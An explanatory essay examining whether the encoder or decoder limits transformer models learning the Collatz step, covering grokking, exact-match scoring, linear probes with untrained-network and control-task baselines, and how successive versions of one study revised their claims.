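# Is the Decoder or the Encoder the Bottleneck in Sequence-to-Sequence Arithmetic Models, and How Can One Tell?

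## What would it mean for the decoder to be the bottleneck?

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes one sequence of symbols as input and outputs another, as in machine translation. Researchers also train these models on arithmetic, where the input is the digits of a number and the output is the digits of some function of that number. Arithmetic suits experiments because every answer is either right or wrong and a short program can generate as many examples as needed.

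Many of these models have an encoder, which turns the input digits into vectors, and a decoder, which reads the vectors and writes the output digits one at a time. When the answers are wrong, the encoder may have failed to work out the features that the task needs, or the decoder may have failed to turn those features into digits. The wrong answers alone don't show which part failed. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado, 2026) studied both kinds of failure in models that predict one step of the Collatz sequence, which is generated by applying a simple rule to whole numbers. The April and June 2026 versions attributed a long delay in learning to the decoder. The October version added controls and dropped that conclusion. Whether the decoder was ever the obstacle depends partly on what "bottleneck" means.

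### The architecture and the task

These models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced. The encoder replaces each token (here, each digit) with a learned vector and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between positions by taking weighted averages, and a small feed-forward network transforms each position separately. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the encoder outputs one vector per input token.

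The decoder's layers do the same two things to the digits written so far, and also apply cross-attention to the encoder's vectors. For the position it is about to fill, the decoder computes a query vector q. Each encoder vector j supplies a key k_j and a value v_j. A softmax over the scores q·k_j/√d, where d is the length of the key vectors, gives the weight on each input position, and the result is the weighted sum of the values. The decoder receives information about the input number only through cross-attention. A linear map, the output head, then turns the decoder's final vector into a score for each possible token. Under greedy decoding, the model writes the token with the highest score, adds it to the decoder's input, and repeats until it writes an end marker.

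The model can be written as y = D(E(x)), where x is the input digits, E(x) is the encoder's vectors, D is the decoder and y is the output digits. This formula omits the dependence of each output digit on the ones before it. During training, the decoder receives the correct earlier digits, which is called teacher forcing. At test time it receives the digits it has already produced, so an early mistake changes its input for every later digit.

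The Collatz step is

T(n) = n/2 if n is even, and T(n) = 3n + 1 if n is odd.

In base 8, the number 173 = 2·64 + 5·8 + 5 is written 255, so the encoder receives the digits 2, 5, 5. Because 173 is odd, its successor is 3·173 + 1 = 520 = 1·512 + 0·64 + 1·8 + 0, and the decoder should write 1, 0, 1, 0 and the end marker. The next integer, 174, is 256 in base 8. It is even, so its successor is 174/2 = 87, which is 127 in base 8. Changing the last input digit from 5 to 6 changes the rule, the length of the answer and most of its digits. The odd rule is harder than the even rule because it involves carrying.

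In the version of the study where Gomezjurado argues that the decoder is the bottleneck, the model has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with hidden states of 256 numbers. The vocabulary in base b has b + 3 tokens, which are the b digits and three special markers, so base 8 has eleven. The integers run from 1 to 10,000, and the evaluation uses 5,000 held out from training.

This design doesn't determine whether the encoder or the decoder does the arithmetic. The encoder could compute all of 520 and leave the decoder little to do except copy it. Or the encoder could pass along the digits 2, 5, 5 almost unchanged, and the decoder would have to find the parity, apply the rule and handle the carries. Both arrangements can give perfect answers. Any claim that the decoder is slow is therefore relative to how much of the computation the encoder leaves to it.

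### Grokking, and what exact match does to a learning curve

The Collatz study was designed to explain grokking, a long delay between fitting the training set and succeeding on unseen inputs. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described it in *Grokking*, where they trained small transformers on tables of operations such as division modulo 97. With half of the division table used for training, accuracy on that half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half took nearly a million steps to reach that level and barely improved before step 100,000.

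*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) defines the delay as the number of steps between training accuracy first reaching 99% and test accuracy first reaching 99%. In one run on addition modulo 97, training accuracy reached 99% at step 1,000 and test accuracy at step 33,000, a delay of 32,000 steps. Other random seeds under the same settings gave delays between 20,000 and 210,000 steps, and one run did not reach 99% test accuracy within 400,000 steps. Because seeds vary this much, comparing a single pair of runs gives only weak evidence that a change to the model shortened the delay.

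The definition requires both training fit, which is accuracy on the examples the model has trained on, and held-out accuracy, which is accuracy on the rest. A held-out curve that stays flat for 40,000 steps is compatible with grokking, but also with ordinary slow learning, which needs a different explanation because the model has not yet fitted its training data.

There is a further difference between the tables and the Collatz task. In the experiments of Power and colleagues each answer is a single token. A Collatz answer has several, and the usual score is exact match, the share of answers in which every digit is right. If each digit is right with probability q and errors are independent, an answer of L digits is fully right with probability q^L. That penalises long answers heavily:

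| Accuracy per digit | Exact match, 4 digits | Exact match, 14 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | below 0.01% |
| 80% | 41% | 4% |
| 90% | 66% | 23% |
| 95% | 81% | 49% |
| 99% | 96% | 87% |

Gomezjurado points out that integers up to 10,000 need as many as 14 digits in binary but at most three in base 32. A model with the same accuracy per digit can therefore seem to succeed in one base and fail in another. The right-hand column also shows how exact match can jump late in training without any sudden change inside the network. Exact match barely rises while digit accuracy climbs steadily from 50% to 80%, and most of the visible rise comes from the last few points of digit accuracy.

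Independence is only an approximation. A model that mistakes an odd number for an even one will tend to get many digits wrong together, and a model that has learned only to halve can score about 50% overall while failing on every odd number. The approximation is still reasonable for a converged model. In the version that blames the decoder, the base-8 model in one comparison got 98% of digits and 93% of answers right, where q^L predicts 92% for four digits and 90% for five. The binary model in the same comparison got 51% of digits right but no complete answers. Gomezjurado interprets the 51% as partial recovery of structure, which seems generous, since guessing each binary digit at random would do about as well.

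### What "the model knows but cannot say" can mean

The title of the paper that the Collatz study builds on, *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton, 2025), suggests that a network holds more than its answers show. Charton trained transformers on long Collatz steps, which take an odd integer to a distant successor in its sequence. Accuracy ranged from 99.7% in bases 24 and 32 down to 25% in base 3. In every base, the models learned one class of inputs after another, where the inputs in each class share a remainder modulo a power of two. Their answers were near-perfect within the learned classes and less than 1% accurate outside them. Charton attributes the difficulty to working out how many times the computation must loop, which is a missing piece of computation rather than trouble writing digits. The title alone therefore does not point to the decoder, and at least four conditions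 could fit it.

The encoder's output may lack the information needed to determine the answer. This happens if the encoder maps two inputs with different answers, such as 173 and 174, to the same vectors, because no decoder could then get both right. Mapping 173 and 1040 to the same vectors would do no harm, since 1040/2 is 520, which is also the answer for 173.

The information may be present but take a lot of computation to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the standard illustration, in which intercepted encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot break the cipher.

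Information in a hidden state may be easy to extract and still go unused. *Representation in large language models* (2025) separates two requirements, that a hidden state carry information about something and that the system itself be able to exploit it. A system can meet both without actually using the information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, give an example from BERT, a language model that produces a vector for each word of a sentence. They estimated that an English sentence carries an average of 31.2 bits of information about its grammatical tree. They then trained a new attention head on BERT's frozen vectors, and it extracted up to 28.0 of those bits. Yet none of BERT's own heads computed attention weights that looked much like grammatical trees. The heads may divide the work among them, so the result leaves open whether BERT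 uses the trees. It does show that the amount of information a component could extract is only an upper limit on the amount it does extract.

Finally, the decoder may use the information correctly but still produce the wrong digit at the output head. Its last hidden state for the second digit of 1010 might separate "0" cleanly from the other digits, while the head's weights still give "2" a higher score. Repairing the head would then be enough to fix the error.

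Any of these conditions can produce a wrong digit, but they call for different remedies. Only a fault at the output head is clearly a decoder problem. Unused information is usually one too, if the decoder could have used it. The disputed case is information that is present but hard to extract. One can blame the encoder for leaving the answer in an awkward form, or the decoder for not having learned to use that form, and much of the disagreement over the Collatz models is about which description is fair.

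### Why it is trivial that the encoder contains the answer

In a deterministic task, the input determines the answer, so the digits 2, 5, 5 contain, in the information-theoretic sense, all the information about 520. An encoder that gives every input a different set of vectors preserves all of this information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved the general result in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Processing can't add information about a label, and an invertible mapping loses none, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence did. Their proof assumes that no two inputs receive identical vectors, and they argue that such a coincidence is extremely unlikely.

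The argument applies equally to an untrained encoder. An encoder with random weights will ordinarily give each of 10,000 integers its own vectors, so a lookup table from vectors to answers could score 100%. But the table needs an entry for every integer and is useless for any it lacks, while a decoder that has found a rule needs far fewer examples. The number of examples needed to learn to extract the answer therefore distinguishes a good encoder from an untrained one, which the mere presence of the answer cannot do.

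One way to put a price on extraction is to limit what the reader can compute. Let V be the set of functions available to the reader. The usable information about an answer A in a representation R is

I_V(R → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | R),

where H_V(A | R) is the lowest average prediction loss that any function in V achieves with access to R, and H_V(A) is the lowest loss without it. If V contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. That is the sense in which training can improve an encoder that started with all the information it will ever have. The experiment on BERT bears this out: the new attention head extracted most of the grammatical information from the trained network's vectors, and did not manage this with an untrained network of the same design.

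Another way is to count examples. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) fixes a tolerated loss ε and measures how many examples a new predictor needs before its loss falls below ε. It fixes the loss rather than the amount of data because the amount of data can change which representation looks better. In its parity example, the label is whether the sum of certain bits in a d-bit string is odd, and the predictor isn't told which bits. One representation supplies the label itself, randomly flipped some of the time, which gives decent accuracy immediately but never improves. The other supplies the raw bits, which help little at first, but d linearly independent examples determine the rule exactly. The noisy label therefore looks better until there is enough data to learn the rule from the raw bits. Comparing two encoders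 at one arbitrary amount of data can mislead in the same way.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures effort in bits, as the length of the message needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the representations. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) builds the limit on data into its definition of information. For the Collatz models, the natural units are examples and training steps, the second of which none of these measures counts directly. Power and colleagues found that smaller training sets still led to perfect generalization, within limits, but required many more steps. It is therefore useful to ask how many examples and how many steps a decoder needs to get the right digits out of an encoder.

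### The two hypotheses

Suppose training is at step t, in the middle of the plateau, and the model's held-out answers are mostly wrong. Call the encoder at this step E_t and the decoder D_t. Each hypothesis is a claim about what would happen if someone replaced one of the two.

According to the decoder hypothesis, the encoder E_t is already good enough. If E_t were left unchanged and the decoder were replaced with one of the same design that had learned to decode its vectors, the model would give correct answers. Training the encoder further would save little time.

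Under the encoder hypothesis, E_t limits the model. Replacing it with a better encoder and training a decoder in the usual way would remove most of the delay, whereas a new decoder trained on E_t would learn about as slowly as the old one.

Replacing the decoder has to include some retraining, because a decoder from another run has learned to read vectors laid out differently and would probably fail on E_t even if both the encoder and the decoder were excellent. The result then depends on the training budget. With unlimited examples and steps, a six-layer decoder might learn the whole Collatz rule from digits that the encoder had hardly processed. The decoder hypothesis would then be meaningless, because it would hold even for an untrained encoder. Pimentel and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have exactly the architecture of the component whose access to information is in question.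 For a Collatz encoder that component is the whole decoder, so the matching probe is a new decoder with the same layers, trained on a limited budget, with an untrained encoder for comparison.

These hypotheses are not the only possibilities. The encoder and decoder train together and adjust to each other, so improving either one might remove some of the delay. The bottleneck would then be the part whose improvement removes more. It is also possible that replacing either part would not help much. If the training set has too few examples to determine how carries work, a new decoder trained on it will make errors unless the encoder has already computed the carries.

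## What was claimed about the Collatz models, and how did the claim change?

The April, June and October 2026 versions of Gomezjurado's study all offer explanations for the same kind of learning curve. The June version extended the April claim about the decoder to more tasks and models. The October version instead tied the delay to the number of distinct integers in the training set.

### The training curve

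The curve comes from the previous section's base-8 model, which has six encoder and six decoder layers. Training used batches of 512 examples, and the longest runs lasted 500,000 steps.

The argument compares exact match with the accuracy of a linear probe, a linear classifier fitted to the encoder's frozen hidden states, here to predict whether the input is even or odd. In the April version, the parity probe was 99.7% accurate by step 2,000, when exact match was only about 38%. Exact match then stayed low until a late jump near step 44,000. The June version gives a final score of 95.7%.

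The plateau is easy to reproduce. The October version includes four base-8 runs, each trained on 1,000 integers from the same range, and all four scored between 34% and 38% at step 10,000. One of them was still at 36% at step 40,000. The timing of the jump is less consistent, so the figure of 44,000 is best taken as describing one run. The run that was at 36% at step 40,000 had not reached 90% when it stopped at step 58,000, while in an experiment in the June version the jump came soon after step 18,000.

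The model learned even inputs before odd ones because halving an even number in base 8 follows a simple rule. Each output digit is half the input digit, rounded down, plus 4 if the digit to its left is odd. For example, 174 is written 256 in base 8. The 2 becomes 1, the 5 becomes 2, and the 6 becomes 3 + 4 = 7 because the 5 is odd, giving 127, which is 87 in base 10. Each output digit depends only on one input digit and whether the digit to its left is odd, so there are only 16 cases to learn.

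The odd rule has no such shortcut. Each digit of 3n + 1 depends on the corresponding digit of n and on the carry from its right, which can depend on digits further right. In base 8, the odd numbers 169 and 171 are written 251 and 253, which differ only in the last digit. Their successors are written 774 and 1002, which have no digit in common and differ in length. Because the model writes the leading digit first, it has to compute the effect of the carries before it writes anything.

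The October version found the same asymmetry in new runs with slightly too little training data to reach 90%. In bases 2, 8 and 16, those models were nearly perfect on even inputs and much less accurate on odd ones. In bases 8 and 16, accuracy on odd inputs fell as the stretch of digits a carry could travel through grew longer.

### Is 38% near chance?

The April abstract described output accuracy during the plateau as "near chance", but the model's exact-match accuracy of 38% was far above chance. It got about 1,900 of the 5,000 held-out integers right. Most answers in this task have four or five base-8 digits, so someone who knew the length of every answer and guessed the digits at random would get about two right.

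The phrase does fit the division table of Power and colleagues, where the answer is one of 97 symbols and guessing succeeds about 1% of the time. A curve that starts at 1% suggests that the network has memorised its training examples and learned nothing general, but a network whose accuracy stays at 38% on unseen inputs has already learned a good deal of the rule.

How much the model has learned depends on which inputs it gets right. Halving every even input correctly would give about 50% accuracy, so a score of 38% could come from a model that gets 76% of even inputs right and no odd ones. The June version more accurately describes a related run, on a map with a different multiplier, as having accuracy that "remains below 50% for the first 50,000 steps". This is what one would expect of a model that has learned most of the easy rule for even inputs and little of the harder rule for odd ones.

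Charton's base-11 model, which predicts long Collatz steps for odd inputs, plateaued at 37% accuracy. It answered more than 95% of inputs correctly if their binary form ended in 001 or 1011, and less than 1% of the rest. These endings cover a quarter and an eighth of all odd numbers, which add up to 37.5%. Gomezjurado's similar figure of 38% is a coincidence, since the two tasks differ. But in either task, a flat curve well above zero can mean that the model has mastered some classes of input and not started to learn others.

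The height of the plateau also depends on the range of the integers, which would be odd if the plateau reflected chance. In the October version, a base-8 model trained on 1,000 integers drawn from 1 to 200,000 scored 15% at step 10,000, less than half the score with 1,000 integers from the smaller range.

Correcting the phrase narrows the gap between the probe and the output, but the probe was still at 99.7% while the model failed on most inputs. The probe's score and the model's score measure tasks of very different difficulty. Parity is a single bit, which a coin toss would get right half the time, while picking out the correct successor takes about 13 bits. Knowing that 173 is odd is enough to choose the rule 3n + 1, but not to work out that the answer is 1010. A network could therefore have perfect parity information and a good decoder and still give wrong answers because no part of it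 had yet computed the carries.

For any large n, 3n + 1 is about six times n/2, so the size of a wrong answer usually shows which rule the model applied. If the wrong answers to odd inputs were mostly close to 3n + 1, the decoder was already using parity and failing at something else. Charton analyzed errors in a similar way and found that in over 90% of failures the model did the right calculation with the wrong number of loops.

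### April and June: the decoder as the cause

The April version took the gap as a sign that the encoder had learned the structure of the task early and the decoder had not yet learned to use it. This is the decoder hypothesis from the previous section.

Probes alone could not establish the claim, because they measure what is in the encoder, not what the decoder needs. The April and June versions therefore also relied on interventions. In an encoder transplant, Gomezjurado froze a trained encoder and trained a new decoder on it to see whether the plateau would disappear. In a decoder rewind, the encoder stayed frozen while its original decoder was reset to an early checkpoint and retrained. Erasure removed the direction that encodes parity from the encoder's hidden states, to test whether the model's answers depended on that direction. Other experiments varied the number of decoder layers,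 the supply of training examples with long carries, and the base. These experiments suit the question and are much stronger than a probe, but what they can prove depends on the comparison runs, above all on how well a decoder learns from an encoder that was never trained.

The June version called the combination of high probe accuracy and low exact match a "shadow-knowledge gap" and argued that it was general. It reported the gap in all nine encoder-decoder models of a sweep over three widths and three depths. It also covered Collatz maps with other multipliers, prediction two Collatz steps ahead, and four-digit addition.

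Two of the extensions stretch the claim the furthest. The first is to decoder-only transformers, in which a single stack of layers reads the input and writes the output. These models have no separate encoder, so the claim becomes that later layers fail to use the information earlier layers hold. In June, Gomezjurado reported that 12-layer models of this kind got no answers right in any of five bases. In base 8, probes for the last digit and for remainders scored at least 95% through layer 8, but their scores fell sharply in the final layers.

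In the October version, however, decoder-only models of the same depth and width all scored above 99% in bases 6, 8, 12 and 16 when trained on 32,000 distinct integers. The June failure was therefore not a general limit of the architecture. A small training set probably doesn't explain all of it either, since in October a model trained on only 1,000 integers still reached about 15% in base 8. The June models scored exactly zero in five bases, which suggests that something else in their set-up was also at fault.

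The second extension is to Pythia-1.4B, a public language model with 1.4 billion parameters, already trained on ordinary text. Before the model had seen any Collatz examples, linear probes recovered n modulo 16 and its successor modulo 8 with 100% accuracy, while exact match was zero. After about 500 steps of training on the task, exact match was at least 97%. The June version presented this as the same gap in a much larger network.

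The resemblance is weak. A model never trained on a task should score zero on it, whatever its hidden states contain, and here the gap closed in hundreds of training steps rather than tens of thousands. Both remainders also depend only on the last two input digits, as noted in the October version, so a probe can succeed even if the network has computed nothing like a Collatz step.

### October: the training set as the cause

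The October abstract is instead about how the way numbers are written changes the amount of data a transformer needs. It reports that the long delay appears only when the training set has few different integers. The base determines how many are enough, and the models need several times fewer in bases where the carry out of a digit depends on that digit alone. It also reports that a probe recovers the input's low-order residues (its remainders modulo small powers of two) as well from an untrained encoder as from a trained one. The abstract no longer attributes the delay to the encoder or the decoder.

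| Version | Explanation of the delay | Main models and tasks | What high probe accuracy means |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The decoder is slow to use what the encoder has learned | Encoder-decoder models on one Collatz step | The encoder has learned the structure early |
| June 2026 | The same | Adds other arithmetic tasks, decoder-only models and Pythia-1.4B | The same, now also in pretrained models |
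| October 2026 | The training set has too few distinct integers | Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models on Collatz steps; encoder-decoder models on division by 3 | Possibly nothing, unless it beats an untrained network and the raw digits |

The October version also states the size of the training set more clearly. The base-8 model that generalizes near step 44,000 trained on 1,000 integers, and the models in this version keep the same training set for the whole run. The June version describes a closely related run as having "1,000 training examples per step", which could be taken to mean that new examples arrived at every step. Drawing 1,000 new integers at each step would cover nearly every available integer within 50 steps, while a fixed set of 1,000 leaves most of them out of training no matter how long the run is.

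The interpretation of the bases also changed. In the earlier comparison, the binary model produced no complete answers, so binary seemed impossible for the model to learn. In October, binary models reached 93% to 94% accuracy with 8,000 distinct integers and at least 99.9% with 32,000. Gomezjurado concluded that the base affects how much data the model needs but not its final accuracy.

The new claim has firmer support than the old one in at least one respect, because Gomezjurado wrote down before training which bases should need fewer integers and which comparisons would decide the matter. The results agreed with the predictions. The paper labels its later analyses, such as that of errors on long carries, as exploratory. Power and colleagues had already linked the amount of training data to the delay before generalization. They reported that training and held-out accuracy tend to rise together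 when the training set is large. When it was small, at around 25% to 30% of one of their tables, removing a further 1% of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40% to 50%.

A shortage of data and a slow decoder could both explain the delay, since a small training set could slow learning by leaving the decoder with too few examples. The October version also reports that during the delay the model is still building features that combine several input digits, and that encoders from later in training are more useful to a new decoder. These findings are harder to reconcile with the April claim because, if correct, they mean that the encoder at step 2,000 had learned parity but was far from finished.

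## Does a successful probe show that the encoder has learned the task?

The April version's argument that the decoder is the bottleneck began with a parity probe that was 99.7% accurate at step 2,000. That score is evidence of learning only if the same probe would be less accurate on an untrained encoder. The October version added this comparison, which the April version lacked, and probes for the remainders that the earlier versions had relied on were just as accurate on an untrained encoder.

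### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the method for networks that classify images. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer, without letting it influence the network. In ResNet-50, a network that recognises objects in photographs, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. A later layer can't contain more information about the photograph than an earlier one, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use.

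Gomezjurado applied the method to the Collatz encoder. The June version describes the procedure in detail:

1. Freeze the model at some training step, so that fitting the probe can't change it.
2. Give the encoder an integer n. For 173, which is 255 in base 8, the final layer outputs one vector of 256 numbers for each digit.
3. Average these vectors over the m positions to get a single vector, z = (h_1 + … + h_m)/m, and rescale each of its coordinates to a common spread.
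4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts a label a from z. For parity, a is 1 if n is odd and 0 if it is even.
5. Measure accuracy on integers that neither the model nor the probe has trained on.

The regression computes

p(a = 1 | z) = σ(w·z + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)),

and chooses the weights w and the offset b to minimise

−Σ [a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖².

The last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights and so discourages the probe from fitting chance patterns in its training sample. For a label with more than two values, such as n mod 16, a softmax over several linear scores replaces σ. As Alain and Bengio point out, fitting the probe is a convex problem. The fitting can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, so a low score isn't the result of a poor initialisation.

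The June version used 5,000 integers that the model had not trained on. It fitted the probe on 4,000 of them and tested it on the other 1,000, so a score of 99.7% means the probe made three mistakes.

### Parity is already in the last digit

An integer written in base 8 is odd exactly when its last digit is odd. Its remainder modulo 8 is the last digit itself, and its remainder modulo 16 depends only on the last two digits. A probe can therefore recover any of these properties if the encoder preserves the final digits, even if it has computed nothing from them.

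The October version tested this by fitting probes to four different inputs. The simplest was the raw digits in one-hot form, which is a list of zeros with a single one for each position to mark which digit is there. The others were the hidden states of an encoder with random weights, of the trained encoder at step 2,000, and of the trained encoder at step 160,000. Of the four quantities that the probes predicted, these two give the sharpest contrast:

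| Input to the probe | Accuracy on n mod 16 | Accuracy on the leading digit of T(n) |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot input digits | 1.000 | 0.607 |
| Random encoder | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Trained encoder, step 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| Trained encoder, step 160,000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The first column is not evidence of learning, because no training was needed to reach the maximum. The one-hot digits are enough because the probe can score each possible remainder from 0 to 15, adding one point if the last digit fits that remainder and one point if the digit before it has the right parity. For example, 173 is 255 in base 8. Its last digit is 5 and the one before it is odd, so the remainder 8 + 5 = 13 gets two points and every other remainder gets at most one.

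The random encoder scores perfectly even though the probe receives only an average over positions, because a layer with random weights transforms each sum of a digit vector and a position vector nonlinearly. A 5 in the last position therefore comes out as a different vector from a 5 in the first. If the encoder had no layers and only added position vectors to digit vectors, the averages for 255, 525 and 552 would be identical, and the probe could not identify the last digit.

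Integers up to 10,000 have at most five digits in base 8, which makes 5 × 8 = 40 combinations of digit and position. The hidden states have 256 dimensions, so 40 random vectors are almost certain to be linearly independent. If they are, a linear map can recover which of them went into an average. Attention between positions and differences in length complicate this, but 256 dimensions are far more than the 40 needed. A random encoder of this size in effect produces a scrambled copy of the one-hot digits, which a linear probe can unscramble.

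The same arithmetic casts doubt on a more detailed result in the June version. Gomezjurado fitted separate probes for successive binary digits of n and reported that the encoder learned the digits in order from coarse to fine. Probes for the second and third digits were over 99% accurate from step 2,000, while the probe for the fourth started at 67.6% and rose slowly to about 96% near step 130,000.

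In base 8, however, the first three binary digits of n belong to the last input digit, and the fourth belongs to the digit before it. The break in the apparent order of learning falls at the boundary between these two input digits. Since the October probes recovered n mod 16 perfectly from a random encoder, the slow rise can't mean the encoder was gradually learning the fourth binary digit. Perhaps early training made the second-last input digit harder to read from the average, or perhaps the two versions' probes differed in some detail. Repeating the June measurement in base 16, where all four binary digits belong to one input digit, would help distinguish between these explanations.

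The June version recommended using probe accuracy to decide when to stop training the encoder, on the grounds that further encoder training is unproductive once the residue probes reach their maximum. This advice fails because the probes are already at their maximum before training begins, so the rule would stop encoder training before the first step.

### What the leading digit adds

The leading digit of the answer is a much better target because it doesn't appear directly in the input. It is also the first thing the decoder has to write. The most common leading digit, 1, begins about 23% of the answers for integers up to 10,000, so even the probe's 60.7% accuracy from raw digits is well above guessing.

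A linear probe on raw digits can't get every answer right, since the effect of one input digit depends on the others. The two inputs in each row below, written in base 8, differ only in the last digit:

| Even input and its successor | Odd input and its successor | Change in leading digit |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 → 1000 | 2001 → 6004 | 1 to 6 |
| 4000 → 2000 | 4001 → 14004 | 2 to 1 |
| 6000 → 3000 | 6001 → 22004 | 3 to 2 |
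| 1000 → 400 | 1001 → 3004 | 4 to 3 |
| 1400 → 600 | 1401 → 4404 | 6 to 4 |

The probe scores each possible leading digit by adding up separate contributions from the input digits, then picks the digit with the highest score. Changing the last input digit from 0 to 1 therefore shifts the score for any given leading digit by the same amount in all five rows. To get the first row right, the shift must favour 6 over 1. The other rows require it to favour 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 4 and 4 over 6. Together, those four requirements mean it favours 1 over 6, which contradicts the first row. So something has to combine parity with the leading digits before the probe can read off the result.

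An encoder with random weights already does some of that combining, which is why it scores 85.2%. A large set of random nonlinear combinations will usually include some useful ones. Alain and Bengio saw the same effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Before any training, its random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%, mostly at the first nonlinear step.

The probe's error on the leading digit was 14.8% with the random encoder, 6.1% with the trained encoder at step 2,000 and 0.5% at step 160,000. So the encoder had learned something by step 2,000, as the April version said, but it had not finished learning, because the error later fell by another factor of about twelve. This evidence is more useful than the parity probe's result, and it supports a different conclusion.

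The decoder could still be the bottleneck. If a linear probe can predict the leading digit correctly 94% of the time at step 2,000, a model that wrote that digit correctly only 60% of the time would be failing to use information that is easy to extract. Checking for this gap requires measuring the model's accuracy on the leading digit, because exact match only scores the whole answer.

### Perfect probes in language models

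The June version reported perfect residue probes for Pythia-1.4B, and results were similar for Pythia-160M, a smaller model from the same family. Before fine-tuning, which is further training on the new task, the smaller model's best probes for n mod 16 and T(n) mod 8 were at least 98% accurate, but its exact match was zero. Exact match reached 97% within 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Gomezjurado concluded that in the larger model "fine-tuning installs the readout, not the features".

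The probed features are again close to the surface form of the input. These probes read the hidden state at the last input digit rather than an average. At the embedding layer, before any attention, that state can contain only the last digit, yet both models' probes for T(n) mod 8 scored 75.5% there.

That is almost exactly what one can work out from the last digit alone. If n is odd, its last digit determines 3n + 1 modulo 8. If n is even, the last digit leaves two possibilities for n/2 modulo 8. When the last digit is 6, for instance, n mod 16 is either 6 or 14, so n/2 mod 8 is either 3 or 7. Someone who knows only the last digit will therefore predict the remainder correctly for all odd inputs and half of the even ones, which is 75%. To reach 100%, later layers only have to add whether the previous digit is odd, which a language model that keeps track of the preceding token will have.

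The June version also reported a gap in four-digit addition. Probes for the carry out of the units column scored between 78% and 87% from the start, while Pythia-1.4B's exact match stayed below 14% for about 2,000 steps. Here too, a simple baseline accounts for most of the probes' accuracy. If the digits are evenly distributed, someone who sees only the units digit of the second number can guess the carry with 75% accuracy. For example, a 9 there produces a carry nine times out of ten, and a 1 only once in ten. The probes did somewhat better, so the hidden states probably contained some information about the first number as well, but the model had not worked out the carry reliably.

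For Pythia-160M, the October version added a check against a network with random weights. It has no such check for Pythia-1.4B, so the larger model's perfect probe scores don't show that pretraining supplied the features. They also don't support the stronger claim that only the readout was missing, because fine-tuning also had to teach the model to halve, triple and carry. Erasure experiments are needed to test whether the fine-tuned model uses the directions these probes find.

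### Untrained networks and control tasks

Researchers who study language had met this problem years earlier. By the time Belinkov (2021) reviewed the literature in *Probing Classifiers*, probing had become a leading way to analyse language models, and doubts about the method had accumulated.

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared trained recurrent networks with an untrained one whose weights were random. They used nonlinear probes with a hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, and its supertag, one of 1,327 much finer labels for its grammatical role. When the probes were trained on all the labelled data, the untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained network on parts of speech and within 8 points on supertags.

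Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising. An untrained network mixes the current word with its neighbours but preserves their identities, and a probe with enough labels can learn which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. They also cut the tagging probes' training data to 1%. Accuracy on the untrained network then fell below that on every trained network, and even below a rule that gives each word its most common tag. Accuracy on the best trained network fell by only 2 points for parts of speech and 9 for supertags.

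Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added a different check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these random tags. No network has any reason to represent them, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define

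selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tried it on ELMo, a language model that outputs a vector for each word in its context, and on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's basic word vectors:

| Network | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
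| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely changed its accuracy on real tags but made it far better at memorising random ones, so a high score from such a probe is weaker evidence about the network. In the last two rows, the probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than the one on an untrained network, but its selectivity is much higher. This suggests that it relied less on the word's identity and more on information ELMo had computed about the word's role. A random-encoder baseline and a control task can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same network, so it is worth using both.

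Linear probes did well in this comparison, but that does not by itself vindicate the Collatz probes, which were also linear, because a control task only helps if its random labels depend on the feature the probe might be exploiting. If each integer had its own random label, the control probe could only guess on the new test integers, and a parity probe would look highly selective. If instead a coin toss set the label for all integers ending in a given digit, for each of the eight possible last digits, a linear probe on raw digits would learn this arbitrary rule perfectly, and the parity probe's selectivity would be zero. The second control is the right one because it targets the last digit, which the parity probe might be exploiting.

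The more recent *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does adapt its controls in this way. Its probes predict whether a patch will succeed, where a patch inserts a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning into another run of the model. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position alone can't give a probe an advantage over this control. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a state whose patch succeeds above one whose patch fails. All 50 main probes scored higher than the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 in one language model and 0.263 in another.

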